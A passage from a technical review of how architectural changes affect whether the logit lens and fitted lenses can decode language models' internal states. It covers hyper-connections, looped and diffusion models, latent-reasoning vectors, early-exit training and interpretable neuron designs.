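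The main new freedom is the order of the streams. Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, point out that relabelling the streams leaves the computation unchanged if the weights are relabelled to match. Because a reordering is a valid mixer, the order can also differ from layer to layer, so what is in stream 1 at layer 10 may be in stream 3 at layer 11. Four streams have only 24 possible orders, far fewer than the possible rotations of a plain network's state.

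Unconstrained HC also allows negative weights, which is more harmful. A model could store the negative of its estimate in one stream and read it back with a negative weight. A lens applied to that stream would rank the model's top token last. mHC prevents this because its read, write and mixing weights are never negative, although that constraint was meant for stability.

Two streams could still use different coordinates if no component ever read from or wrote to both and the mixer kept them separate. How much this matters depends on how trained models use their streams.

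### How trained models use their streams

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, studied DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, 43 layers and four streams of 4,096 numbers each. The model reads from and writes to the streams at 86 places, one for each attention or MLP part. The effective number of streams at each place is 1/Σⱼpⱼ², where pⱼ is stream j's share of the weight there. It is 2 if two streams have half the weight each, and 4 if all four have a quarter each. It averaged 2.0 for reading and 1.8 for writing.

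No single stream had the largest read weight throughout the network. Stream 0 or 1 had it at 32 of 44 places in layers 0 to 21, and stream 2 or 3 had it at 36 of 42 places in the later layers. A lens that followed one stream through the whole network would, for much of the network, decode a vector that the model hardly reads.

The streams start as identical copies, but from layer 1 onward their average cosine similarity is 0.40. Unrelated vectors of this length would typically score within about 0.02 of zero, so the streams are much more similar than chance. They still differ enough that decoding them separately could give different tokens.

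Most of the mixing happens in the first half of the network. At a typical place in layers 0 to 21, about 9% of what a stream receives through the skip path comes from the other three streams, compared with about 2% in layers 22 to 42. To test which of this mixing mattered, Zhao and colleagues changed the trained model's weights and measured its *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

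| Change | Perplexity | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.16 | – |
| No mixing in layers 22–42 | 11.37 | 1.9% |
| No mixing in layers 0–21 | 15.78 | 41% |
| Each mixer in layers 0–21 fixed at its average | 11.18 | 0.2% |
| Each part writes only to its top two streams | 12.72 | 14% |

In the second half of the network, where the logit lens usually works best, each stream is therefore close to an ordinary residual stream with an unchanged skip path. In the first half, the streams exchange content in nearly the same proportions for every token, so a lens fitted to each layer could correct for the exchange. The weakly used streams still matter, since accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 96% to 58% when only the top two write weights were kept.

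In smaller models, one stream can dominate almost completely. Alimaskina and colleagues trained mHC-lite models with four streams and found that the models' parts mostly read from and wrote to the same stream. They also trained a *sparse crosscoder*, a sparse autoencoder that uses one set of features to reconstruct all four streams. From layer 4 onward, most features were strongest in the dominant stream. They suggest that a small early advantage reinforces itself, because when a stream receives more output, its vector grows longer and contributes more to what later parts read. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) also found mixers close to the identity in three constrained designs, in a model with 750 million weights.

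A collapsed model is easier to read with a lens, because there is in effect only one stream to decode. But collapse wastes capacity, so engineers have reason to prevent it. Alimaskina and colleagues gave each initial copy its own learned scale factors, which made the streams more equal and lowered perplexity from 26.2 to 25.7 in their medium-sized model. *xHC* (2026) uses 16 streams, and each part of the model updates only four of them. It also adds filtered versions of the MLP outputs at neighbouring tokens to what each MLP writes. The filters have separate weights for each coordinate, so the streams no longer receive copies of a single vector, which weakens the argument for a shared format. In a model with 18 billion weights, xHC had an average benchmark score of 48.8, compared with 44.8 for mHC.

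### Reading multi-stream models

The only matched lens readings so far come from an informal comparison of three language models, each with 781 million weights and 36 layers. One has ordinary skip connections, one uses mHC and one uses mHC-lite, and their other settings are the same. All three predict the next token correctly about 38% of the time.

| Model | Layer at which the lens reaches 90% of its final accuracy |
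|---|---|
| mHC | 22 |
| Ordinary skip connections | 31 |
| mHC-lite | 35 |

mHC appears to make a model readable nine layers earlier, but each kind of model was trained only once. The two multi-stream models differ only in how they satisfy the same constraint, yet they become readable 13 layers apart. Either the way they satisfy it matters more than having several streams, or chance differences between runs are large enough to produce the whole pattern. The results could also depend on which stream or combination of streams was decoded. On one prompt, three of the four mHC streams decoded to the same final token, while the mHC-lite streams gave different ones.

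The comparison also tested attention-head detectors. The usual detector for *previous-token heads*, which attend to the token just before the current one, looks for a diagonal stripe in the attention pattern. It failed on the mHC model, where the heads that did this job tended to concentrate their attention on a few positions. Finding them required disabling heads and tracing the effects. The detector for induction heads still worked.

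In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) tested whether streams with similar contents are interchangeable. In an mHC model of the same size, they set two streams to zero at one layer, then restored one and measured how much of the damage to the model's predictions this undid. For streams 0 and 2, restoring either one undid at least three-quarters of the damage. For streams 1 and 3, restoring stream 3 undid 82% of the damage but stream 1 only 67%, even though their contents were fairly similar. Decoding the same token from two streams therefore doesn't show that the model relies on both equally.

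The *R-lens*, a version of the Jacobian lens adapted to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, simplifies the derivatives so that errors build up less over many layers. For example, suppose a gated MLP multiplies two numbers that both equal x. The output is x² and the derivative is 2x, so multiplying the derivative by the input gives 2x², twice the actual output. The R-lens halves each factor's contribution, which gives x². It also treats the size used in normalization as a constant. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it does the same with the mHC mixing weights, even though these depend on the state.

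The test used prompts like those of Gurnee and colleagues and counted how often the known intermediate concept appeared among a layer's top ten tokens. The R-lens did better than the Jacobian lens on all but the smallest models, and its lead was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On two-step questions, erasing the R-lens's directions from that model also reduced accuracy more than erasing those of the Jacobian or logit lens. The middle layers of a large mHC model therefore have fitted readability. The R-lens's large lead on DeepSeek-V4-Flash can't be credited to mHC, because that model was also the largest tested. The published lenses come from only 25 prompts, according to *DeepSeek-V4-Flash — early-lens & J-lens artifacts*.

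### Attention over earlier layers

*Attention Residuals* replace the running sum altogether. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that Kimi K3 uses them in place of standard residual connections. Each layer's input is a weighted average of the embedding, v₀, and the outputs of all earlier layers, as *Depth Memory* (2026) sets out:

aₗ = α₀v₀ + α₁v₁ + … + αₗ₋₁vₗ₋₁

The weights are positive and sum to 1. They depend on how well each normalized output matches a *query*, a vector the layer learns during training. According to Kimi's *Interactive research explainer*, the motivation is that an ordinary stream dilutes early contributions and later layers cannot selectively retrieve them.

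Each layer's output is multiplied by a single number, as in hyper-connections, so its coordinates aren't rotated. Many later layers average the same outputs in different proportions, which again requires a common format. But the network no longer keeps a running estimate of its final output. Suppose two earlier layers output (1, 0) and (0, 1). If one layer weights them 0.9 and 0.1 and the next weights them 0.1 and 0.9, the input turns by 77 degrees even though both layers average the same two vectors. A middle layer's input may therefore be a mix that suits that layer but has little to do with the final output.

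The logit lens also no longer gives the prediction the model would make if all later blocks added nothing. A closer equivalent would be to apply the final layer's query to the outputs so far and decode the resulting average.

In practice, large models keep some ordinary addition. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that sums outputs as usual within groups of four transformer blocks and uses attention only to combine the groups. The standard argument about skip connections applies to the partial sum within each group.

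The attention weights record how much of each earlier output goes into each layer's input. They suggest where to look, but finding out which outputs the model uses still takes an intervention. Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, compared the weights with the effects of such interventions in a 600-million-parameter model, on prompts that ask it to look up a value in a short list. Cutting off access to the embedding reduced accuracy from 54% to 24%, about chance for four options, and nearly all of that effect came from the MLPs in the first third of the network. The most recently completed group received 9 to 10% of the attention weight, yet cutting it off made no detectable difference.

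Some evidence suggests that a fitted lens also works on this design. Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models, ran the Jacobian lens on Kimi K3. When the model was asked to compute (4+17)*2+7, the readings included 21 and 42 before the model had written either number. This was one of ten examples, with no comparison to the logit lens, so the result doesn't show whether the correction was needed.

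### Normalizing the skip path

Post-norm, a much older change to the skip path, sets the state to norm(h + F(h)), which rescales everything carried forward at every step. *Poolformer* (2025) calls pre-norm more interpretable because the pre-norm stream is a plain sum.

Rescaling a vector doesn't rotate it, so post-norm layers still share their coordinates. But the normalization usually includes a learned scale factor for each coordinate, and in a post-norm model these factors act on the skip path itself. A coordinate with a factor of 1.1 at each of 24 steps would grow almost tenfold relative to one with a factor of 1.

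The larger problem is probably that normalization repeatedly shrinks older content. Suppose the state and each block's output both have length 1 and are at right angles. Their sum has length 1.41, and normalization shrinks it back to 1, leaving the old state at 71% of its previous size. After 24 such steps, the cosine between the starting and final states is 0.0002, compared with 0.71 over the last 24 blocks in the earlier pre-norm example. Trained blocks can write shorter or better-aligned vectors, so real models may lose content more slowly. Still, a plain lens would probably work over fewer layers in a post-norm model than in a pre-norm one.

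Direct evidence is scarce. A reader of "interpreting GPT" pointed out earlier work on BERT, and because BERT is a post-norm model, that work is a precedent for decoding one. But there is no test on a pair of models that differ only in where they normalize. *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (2026) notes that recent models such as Gemma 3 use both kinds of normalization. These models don't supply that test, because Gemma's second normalization acts on a block's output before the addition and doesn't change the skip path.

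### Weakening the skip path with depth

Skip connections can also preserve content that hinders the model, as Lys and colleagues argued for language models. In *Residual Connections Harm Generative Representation Learning*, a paper from the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues weakened these connections throughout image models. They multiplied the skip path by a factor that falls linearly from 1 at the start of the network to a chosen minimum, often 0.6, at the last layer. Most of their tests used masked autoencoders, in which an encoder sees an image with random patches hidden and a decoder fills in the missing pixels.

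The researchers then tested how well the encoder's final states separated photographs into 1,000 classes. One method assigned each image the most common class among the images with the most similar states, without training a classifier. Its accuracy rose from 27.4% with ordinary skip connections to 63.9% with weakened ones. A linear classifier trained on the states improved from 67.8% to 72.7%. Shrinking only the blocks' outputs gave almost no benefit, which suggests the gain came from weakening the skip path. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to removing an "echo" of shallow, detailed features from the deeper layers.

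This is consistent with the 2020 explanation, because a masked autoencoder outputs pixels. States that separate dogs from cats are more useful to a person but may be further from the output format. The encoder could pass details to the decoder through extra long-range connections. Without these connections, the linear classifier's accuracy on a smaller dataset fell from 83.6% to 61.5%, below the ordinary model's 76.5%. Weakening the skip path may therefore have made the states easier to read in terms of human categories but harder to decode with the model's own output layer. These two kinds of readability conflict less in a language model, because its output is already made of words.

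Training became unstable when the minimum was 0.4 or lower, and the researchers say the method doesn't extend easily to *contrastive learning*, which trains a network to give different images different states.

*DuoJEPA* (2026) learns to translate between the states of an image network and a text network trained separately. When the translation layer had skip connections, training drew the two networks' own coordinate systems together until copying a state worked as a translation. The designers wanted a real translation, so they removed the skip connections from that layer.

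### Transformers without skip connections

Deleting the skip connections from a transformer without other changes usually makes it train very poorly. In *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* (2023), the training loss of a 36-block model without them got stuck at around 7.5. A skipless model with attention redesigned to preserve signals through the layers matched the ordinary one, but needed five times as many training steps.

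The skip around attention seems to matter more than the one around the MLP. *A Reproducibility Study of Partial Residual Ablations in Pre-LN Transformers* (2026) removed each kind separately in models with 124 million weights. Removing the skip around each MLP raised the loss from 4.58 to 6.04. Removing the one around attention raised it to 7.57, almost as high as with both removed.

Better starting weights can make up for much of this. *Simplifying Transformer Blocks* (2023) removed the skip around attention and started the matrices that carry information through attention as either the identity, which leaves the coordinates unchanged, or a random rotation. The identity essentially matched a standard pre-norm block, and the rotations came close. The two differ greatly in readability because the identity starts the layers in the same coordinates, even without a skip connection. With a separate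 random rotation in each layer, the network starts out much like the one nostalgebraist imagined, which works but which the logit lens can't read.

*The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* found that skipless transformers can avoid extreme activations, which makes them easier to store in low precision, though with some loss of accuracy. Training starts from random rotations and uses an optimizer that, like Muon, works on whole matrices.

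No one appears to have published a decoding of the middle layers of a skipless language model. The closest evidence is the toy problem of Lippl and colleagues, where early readings were meaningless in a plain network. A direct test would be to train two skipless transformers, one initialized at the identity and the other with random rotations, and apply both the logit lens and the tuned lens to each. If the logit lens worked only on the first, a common starting point would be enough for direct readability, and the skip connection would matter mainly because it provides one. If the logit lens failed on both while the tuned lens succeeded, the layers would have diverged during training, and a permanent skip path would be needed to keep them aligned.

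## Recurrent, looped and diffusion models

A model can keep its skip connections and still change what counts as a layer or a step. If skip connections are the main reason middle layers decode into words, the logit lens should work on such models too.

### Recurrent networks

A transformer's attention uses every earlier token, so long texts take a lot of computation to process. A *recurrent neural network* (RNN) instead compresses the earlier text into a memory of fixed size, which it updates at each token. Mamba and RWKV are modern RNNs. Like transformers, they are stacks of layers, and each layer adds its output to a residual stream.

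Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, fitted tuned lenses to three Mamba models with 790 million to 2.8 billion weights and to a 3-billion-weight RWKV-v4, and compared the results with a similarly sized transformer's. As in transformers, the tuned lens predicted the text better than the logit lens at every layer and improved steadily with depth. In the later layers, the logit lens did about equally well on Mamba and RWKV. In the earliest layers it did much worse on Mamba, because Mamba uses weight tying and the lens returned the input token, as it does for BLOOM and OPT.

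Paulo and colleagues had expected the lenses to transfer because the reasoning behind them requires only pre-norm residual blocks, with or without attention. They were less sure about post-norm models. Their experiment shows that direct and fitted readability don't depend on attention, but it can't show that skip connections are necessary, since all the models have them.

Both lenses read the residual stream, not the RNN's memory. The memory affects the output, since Paulo and colleagues could steer Mamba and RWKV-v5 by adding a vector to it. In RWKV-v5 the memory consists of matrices, which the unembedding can't decode.

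*Density Field State Space Models* (2026) applied the logit lens to Mamba-2. At layer 3, a classifier predicted the category of fact a prompt was about with 94% accuracy, but the lens returned fragments such as "dust" and "undle". By layer 33, the lens returned suitable words, such as "author" for prompts about writers. The early layers are therefore not directly readable, though the classifier may only have been picking up the wording of the prompts.

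### Looped models

A *looped model* runs the same layers several times before it outputs a token, which adds computation without adding weights. Ouro-2.6B sends the state through its 48 layers four times. During training, the unembedding produces a prediction after every pass, and each one counts towards the loss.

Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that Geiping and colleagues released in 2025, loops only its four middle layers. Two opening layers process the text before the loop, and two closing layers, the *coda*, prepare the output after it. Before each pass through the loop, a learned matrix combines the current state with the opening layers' output, a step known as *input injection*.

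Weight sharing should help keep the passes in one coordinate system, even without skip connections. In a plain network with separate weights, we can apply a different rotation to the state after each layer without changing the output. If every pass uses the same weights, the rotation has to be the same after every pass.

This argument doesn't cover the layers within a pass, which have different weights. The shared layers can also rotate the state. The logit lens failed on the earlier example network, which rotated its state by 2 degrees per layer, even though the weights were the same at every depth. In Huginn, the injection matrix interrupts the skip path between passes, so the state may also change format there.

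Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four models for 128 passes to test whether their states settle. The states of Huginn, Parcae (770 million weights) and a Llama model converted to looping settled quickly. Each layer approached its own fixed state, so these models ended up repeating a cycle of states. The states of the fourth model, a version of Ouro with 1.4 billion weights, kept drifting.

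Whether a model settles depends partly on how much of the old state each pass carries forward. Suppose a pass keeps half of the old state and adds a vector e. Starting from zero, the state is e, then 1.5e, then 1.75e, and it approaches 2e. If the pass kept all of the old state, as an ordinary skip connection does, the state would be e, 2e, 3e and so on. Blayney and colleagues trained models of about 140 million weights in which they could set this fraction. The size of the state stabilized at 0.25 but kept growing at 1.0, where predictions also got worse when the model ran for more passes than in training.

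Once a model's state stops changing from one pass to the next, a lens decodes the same tokens at a given layer on every pass. Different layers can still decode to different tokens, and the state may not decode to sensible words.

### Changes of format within a loop

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, ran Huginn for 16 passes on arithmetic questions such as (9 + 8) * 2 and decoded every state with both the logit lens and the *coda lens*. The coda lens sends the state through the model's last two layers before decoding it. Neither lens requires fitting. The coda lens resembles the version of the logit lens that nostalgebraist devised for GPT-Neo.

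| State decoded | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| After the first core layer | Mostly numbers | General words, such as "answer" |
| After the fourth core layer | Unrelated words, such as "friendships" | Almost entirely numbers |

The readings switched back and forth like this on every pass. Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer's output has an unusual format because both the coda and the next pass have to use it. They also looked for intermediate results, like the 17 in this example, using questions whose intermediate results were single digits. The intermediate result didn't become prominent before the final answer, so they found little sign of step-by-step reasoning.

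Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, got a different result for the fourth layer. On eight chat prompts, the logit lens gave the model's actual next token a higher probability at that layer than at the other core layers. The disagreement may be due to the prompts or the measures. Lu and colleagues averaged the token's rank, and a few very poor ranks can dominate such an average.

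The lens's top token matched Huginn's next token at 15 to 25% of positions throughout the loops. In Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer, the match rate never exceeded 9% in layers 8 to 40. Wang and Reid think Huginn scores higher because of how it was trained. The number of passes varies from example to example during training, so the same output layers have to work on states from many depths.

In Ouro-2.6B, the match was 1 to 7% within a pass but 64 to 71% at the end of each pass, where training applies the unembedding. Blayney and colleagues saw the same pattern in the smaller Ouro, where logit-lens accuracy in later passes fell in the early layers and recovered towards the end. Ouro's states therefore leave the output format and return to it on every pass, even though the model has skip connections and shared weights.

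A fitted map can recover some of what the logit lens misses, but only over a limited distance. Wang and Reid fitted a Jacobian lens from each of Ouro's layers to the final output, and the first three passes decoded to punctuation. The readings made sense when they instead fitted the lens to the end of the layer's own pass. For a prompt about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", the first pass decoded to words like "boots" and "footwear", and the second to "Italy".

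A map from the second pass to the third lost "Italy", although both passes represented it. Wang and Reid conclude that Ouro converts its results into a token-like format at the end of each pass, and that the next pass must compute the concept again. Their result shows that an average derivative can't track the concept from one pass to the next. A tuned lens might still do so, because it can use any regular correlation between the two passes.

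In Huginn, the Jacobian lens works over about two passes. Lenses aimed at the ends of passes 8 and 12 were almost identical (cosine similarity 0.9991), so a lens fitted to one pass can be reused on others. Shifting one lens by a single pass reduced the similarity to 0.43. The lenses match so closely partly because the model's state settles, and the same weights applied to nearly the same state have nearly the same derivative. In Ouro, the average similarity between corresponding lenses was 0.885.

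Huginn seems to recompute its estimate from the input on each pass, rather than keeping a running sum as an ordinary residual stream does. A steady reading therefore doesn't mean that the state is storing the answer. Wang and Reid replaced the injected input with that of a slightly different prompt partway through the computation, and the model always gave the new prompt's answer, even when they made the switch at pass 12 of 16.

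### Reasoning in vectors

Many current models reason by writing out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Coconut and CODI are training methods that replace these written steps with vectors. At each reasoning step, the model's final-layer state becomes the next input without first being turned into a token, though CODI passes it through a small extra network. Since the unembedding normally converts final-layer states into token predictions, these vectors might well be directly readable, but they don't have to resemble any token.

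In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) applied both methods to GPT-2 Small (124 million weights) and Llama 3.2 1B. One problem was to work out how long it takes to finish 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. In a Coconut model, the top tokens for three of the vectors were 30, 40 and 70, the two subtotals and the answer.

To test this more widely, they searched the top ten tokens of every vector for all the numbers in a correct worked solution. When the model's answer was right, they found a complete solution in 65 to 93% of cases, depending on the model. They found solutions taken from other problems only 2 to 8% of the time. In these counts, the inputs to a calculation didn't have to appear in the vectors if they were in the question. When those inputs had to appear in the vectors too, the rate of complete solutions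 fell to between 8 and 17% in every model except the smaller Coconut one, so the vectors mostly reveal the results of calculations and not their inputs.

They also changed numbers in the question and checked whether the decoded results changed to match. In the smaller Coconut model, they could verify a full solution, with every step passing all three checks, for 67% of correct answers. Moving from GPT-2 to Llama lowered Coconut's rate of verified solutions by up to 49 percentage points but made little difference for CODI.

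A vector can decode to a correct intermediate result even if the model doesn't reason through its vectors. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained a control version of GPT-2 Small with learned placeholder tokens instead of the vectors that CODI passes from step to step. States at the placeholders decoded to correct intermediate results more often than CODI's vectors did, but the control model depended less on those states. Removing the placeholders lowered its accuracy on arithmetic from 26% to 21%, while removing CODI's vectors lowered CODI's accuracy from 42% to 26%.

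The same objection applies to patterns across steps. *Scratchpad Thinking* describes a cycle in CODI in which even-numbered steps store numbers and odd-numbered steps operate on them. Aswal and colleagues found a similar alternation in the readings of models without CODI's training, including one trained only on written reasoning. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that Coconut and CODI models usually gave the same answers to logic puzzles without any of their vectors.

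There is less evidence on fitted readability. *Latent reasoning sprint 1 tuned lens and logit lens on CODI*, an informal study, reports that a tuned lens fitted to CODI's vectors did worse than one fitted to ordinary text. It suggests that this is because the vectors stay close to the format of text, though one of its lenses was fitted to only 500 examples. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) uses a separate trained decoder to turn a model's vectors back into written reasoning. The decoded text contained every intermediate result in the right order on about half of the questions, more than the unembedding recovered from other models. Both the model and the decoder differ in that comparison, so either could explain the result.

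Coconut and CODI learn from written solutions, which may be why their vectors resemble words. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the logit lens may fail on models that learn to reason in vectors during pretraining. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* reports that standard interpretability tools fail on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, another system that reasons in its internal states.

### Text diffusion

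A text-diffusion model generates many tokens at once and then revises them. DiffusionGemma has 30 layers and 26 billion weights, of which about 4 billion are active per token, according to *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026). The model starts with a *canvas* of up to 256 random tokens. At each step it predicts every position, keeps the high-confidence predictions and replaces the rest with new random tokens.

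The model also passes a vector for each position to the next step, an average of all the token embeddings weighted by their predicted probabilities. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 and "dog" 0.3, the vector is 0.7 times the embedding of "cat" plus 0.3 times that of "dog". The vector is built from words, but small differences among the probabilities of 262,144 tokens could carry information that nobody would notice.

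Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, tested this by keeping only the tokens with a probability above 3% and giving all the others equal probabilities. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. In ordinary conversations, at least 85% of the tokens above the threshold matched or resembled a token that ended up at the same position or within ten positions of it. A token counted as resembling another if it was among that token's 50 nearest neighbours. This criterion accepts at most about 1,100 tokens, or 0.4% of the vocabulary, so chance alone can't explain the result, although common words would match more often than rare ones.

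*Opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through something a person can read. If the vectors between DiffusionGemma's steps are unreadable, its opaque serial depth over 48 steps is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model, which writes one token at a time. The ratio is 1.1 if the vectors are readable.

These experiments decode the state passed between steps, after the last layer, not the middle layers within a step. That state is directly readable, probably because the model sends it through the vocabulary at every step, which neither skip connections nor weight decay would guarantee. Engels and colleagues caution that models with a different design or training could be much more opaque.

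Readable states also don't make the whole process easy to follow, because later words can influence earlier ones. When asked to state how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 and then give its reasoning, DiffusionGemma first settled on 9, then filled in the reasoning and changed the answer to 8. In another test, it had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. It often wrote the 3 first, used it to work out the following numbers, and then replaced it, so the 3 never appeared in the finished text. *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters*, a summary of the study, judges that the model's method of reaching an answer is still harder to reconstruct than that of a model that writes in order.

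## Training networks to be readable on purpose

DiffusionGemma and Ouro are readable at the points where the model or its training decodes the state into words. Researchers have also tried training ordinary transformers so that the state at every layer can be decoded into words, and training networks to have readable neurons or readable weights. The added computation ranges from almost none to a thousandfold increase.

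### A loss at every layer

The usual motive for making middle layers decodable is speed. If the reading halfway through the network is already right, the model can stop there, a technique known as *early exit*. Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Tracing Representation Progression*, train for it with an *aligned loss*:

λ₁ · loss(h₁) + λ₂ · loss(h₂) + … + λₙ · loss(hₙ)

As before, loss(hₗ) is the loss of the logit-lens reading at layer l. Ordinary training includes only the last term. The weights λₗ = 2l/(n(n + 1)) grow with depth. In a 12-layer network, the first reading gets 1.3% of the total weight and the last gets 15%.

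A single classifier can work on every layer only if the layers share coordinates. Jiang and colleagues tested whether the layers of an ordinary image transformer do so by comparing two measures of similarity between layers. Rotating one layer's states would change their cosine similarity with another layer's states, but not the second measure, which compares how the images are arranged relative to one another. The two measures followed each other closely, so there is apparently little rotation between layers. The researchers attribute this to the skip connections.

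They first tried rewarding high cosine similarity between each state and the final one, but this barely improved the readings. Similar states can still decode to different tokens. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026) treats state similarity as necessary but not sufficient for early exit, and compares the decoded probabilities and the top ten tokens separately.

Older early-exit networks had a separate classifier for each layer, so each layer's state only had to be readable by the classifier fitted to it. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, networks with shared and separate classifiers were about equally accurate at each layer, but the shared classifier made the layers' states more similar. Sharing a classifier also uses fewer weights, since separate classifiers would increase the smallest GPT-2 from 117 million weights to 542 million.

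With ordinary training, the network classified 80.3% of the ImageNet photographs correctly. The aligned network, which stopped as soon as it was confident enough, classified 78.0% correctly and ran 1.36 times as fast. Some of the lost accuracy comes from stopping early, so the training itself may have reduced accuracy by less than that. *DEED* (2023), which applies early exit to transformers with a separate encoder and decoder, reports that a plain loss on every decoder layer makes the final layer less accurate, so it gives the final layer's loss extra weight. It also puts a small trained layer between the early layers and the output, so their readability is again fitted.

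The method works on language models too. After Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with the aligned loss, its middle layers predicted text better than those of a normally fine-tuned copy. *LayerSkip* (2024), from Meta, combines a shared exit with random skipping of layers during training. When the trained model generates text, its early layers write a draft, and the remaining layers check and correct it. This made summarization up to 2.16 times as fast, a speedup that requires the early readings to agree with the final ones fairly often.

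Aligned training also changes the computation it makes visible. On CIFAR-10, the standard 12-layer network's readings improved through the last layer. The aligned network had nearly reached its best training accuracy by about layer 7, so its later layers added little. Someone reading that network would see the answer at an earlier layer, but not necessarily how the network reached it. In the earlier question about the colour of Mars, the informative reading was "Mars", but an aligned loss would penalize it because the correct output is "red".

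Computing the loss on fewer outputs can leave a network more positions for intermediate results. *Training a Transformer to Compose One Step Per Layer* describes small transformers that combine a sequence of the six symmetries of a triangle (rotations and reflections), where order matters. For a sequence of six, a network can either work one step at a time, using a table of the 36 ways to combine two symmetries, or memorize the answers to all 46,656 sequences. Standard transformers trained to predict every token always memorized. When the loss covered only the answer, some learned to work step by step and wrote intermediate results at the other positions.

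In one 8-layer network, the logit lens found these intermediate results in order between layers 1 and 5, although the second result was barely above chance. The results remained after the researcher switched to the usual loss on every token. The lens found no intermediate results in a network of the same design trained with the usual loss throughout. Zeroing the states where the results should appear ruined the first network's accuracy but not the other's, so the first network was using what the lens found. Both networks ended training on the same objective, so the difference in readability came from their earlier training. The outcome also depended on the random seed, and the networks had only 96 dimensions.

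### Units that respond to one thing

Other methods aim at unit readability. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to discourage neurons with several unrelated meanings by replacing GELU with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

SoLU's softmax runs across the neurons of a layer, so strong neurons suppress weak ones. For example, the four-neuron patterns (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 1, −1) both have length 2, but SoLU turns the first into (1.42, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06), which has a length of only 0.63. A feature therefore keeps more of its magnitude if it has a neuron to itself.

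SoLU alone hurt performance as much as shrinking the model by 30 to 50%. Adding a LayerNorm after it removed this loss, but the LayerNorm can also undo SoLU's suppression, as when it turns the second pattern back into exactly (1, −1, 1, −1). The researchers read the neurons before the LayerNorm, where spread-out features are faint and easy to miss. They suspect that the network uses the LayerNorm to "smuggle" these features through. One neuron seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", but many more of its weak activations were unrelated to either word after the LayerNorm than before it.

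To measure the benefit, some of the researchers looked at text that strongly activated a neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They had a minute or two to find one rule that covered at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of neurons with such a rule from about 35% to 60%. In a 64-layer model with 50 billion weights, the share was 42% (25 of 60 neurons) with SoLU and 33% (20 of 60) without it, a difference that could easily be chance. In a note added later, the researchers say they have become more pessimistic about this test. A neuron can have one meaning when it is strongly active and several when it is weakly active, and a design that makes the strong activations easier to interpret may not affect the weak ones.

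Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, builds the units out of logical operations. Each unit computes two numbers, its operands:

A = σ(a · x), B = σ(b · x)

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Half of the units output A · B ("A and B"), and the other half output A · (1 − B) ("A and not B"). If A is 0.9 and B is 0.2, the outputs are 0.18 and 0.72. The values that attention heads move between positions have the same form. Training places no restriction on what a unit writes to the stream.

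An operand of 0.5 is hard to interpret, so Oskin added a *crispness penalty*, v(1 − v), for each operand v. The penalty is highest, at 0.25, when v = 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. When he applied it to the feed-forward (MLP) operands, most of them took the same value for every input. The model's perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, rose from 153 to 240.

The reason becomes clearer if we average the penalty over many inputs. Let μ be the operand's mean. Its variance is E[v²] − μ², so

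E[v(1 − v)] = μ − E[v²] = μ(1 − μ) − variance

The penalty is zero for both a useful detector and an operand stuck at 0, because its two terms are equal in each case. A detector that is 1 on a quarter of inputs and 0 on the rest has μ(1 − μ) = 0.1875 and a variance of 0.1875, while the stuck operand has zero for both terms.

The identity implies that, for a fixed mean, more variance lowers the penalty, contrary to Oskin's description of the penalty as a variance-minimizer. The collapse is easier to explain by the fact that the penalty moves values below 0.5 towards 0 and values above 0.5 towards 1. If an operand varies between 0.1 and 0.4 depending on the input, all its values move towards 0 unless the prediction loss counteracts this. Near 0, the sigmoid is almost flat, so the gradient is too small to move them back.

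Oskin's repair is a second penalty, the *variance floor*:

max(0, 1 − variance/0.003)

This penalizes constants and falls to zero once the variance reaches 0.003. Another change let each unit learn how much to blend its logical operation with an ordinary GELU.

| Training | Readable feed-forward operands | Readable attention values | LAMBADA perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crispness penalty | 2% | 20% | 240 |
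| Variance floor added | 25% | 45% | 144 |
| Learned blend with GELU added | 78% | 50% | 143 |

The final model, with 125 million weights and 12 layers, predicts text about as well as a conventional one of the same size. Oskin trained each version only once. The model's units are not purely logical, since the GELU share averages about a fifth.

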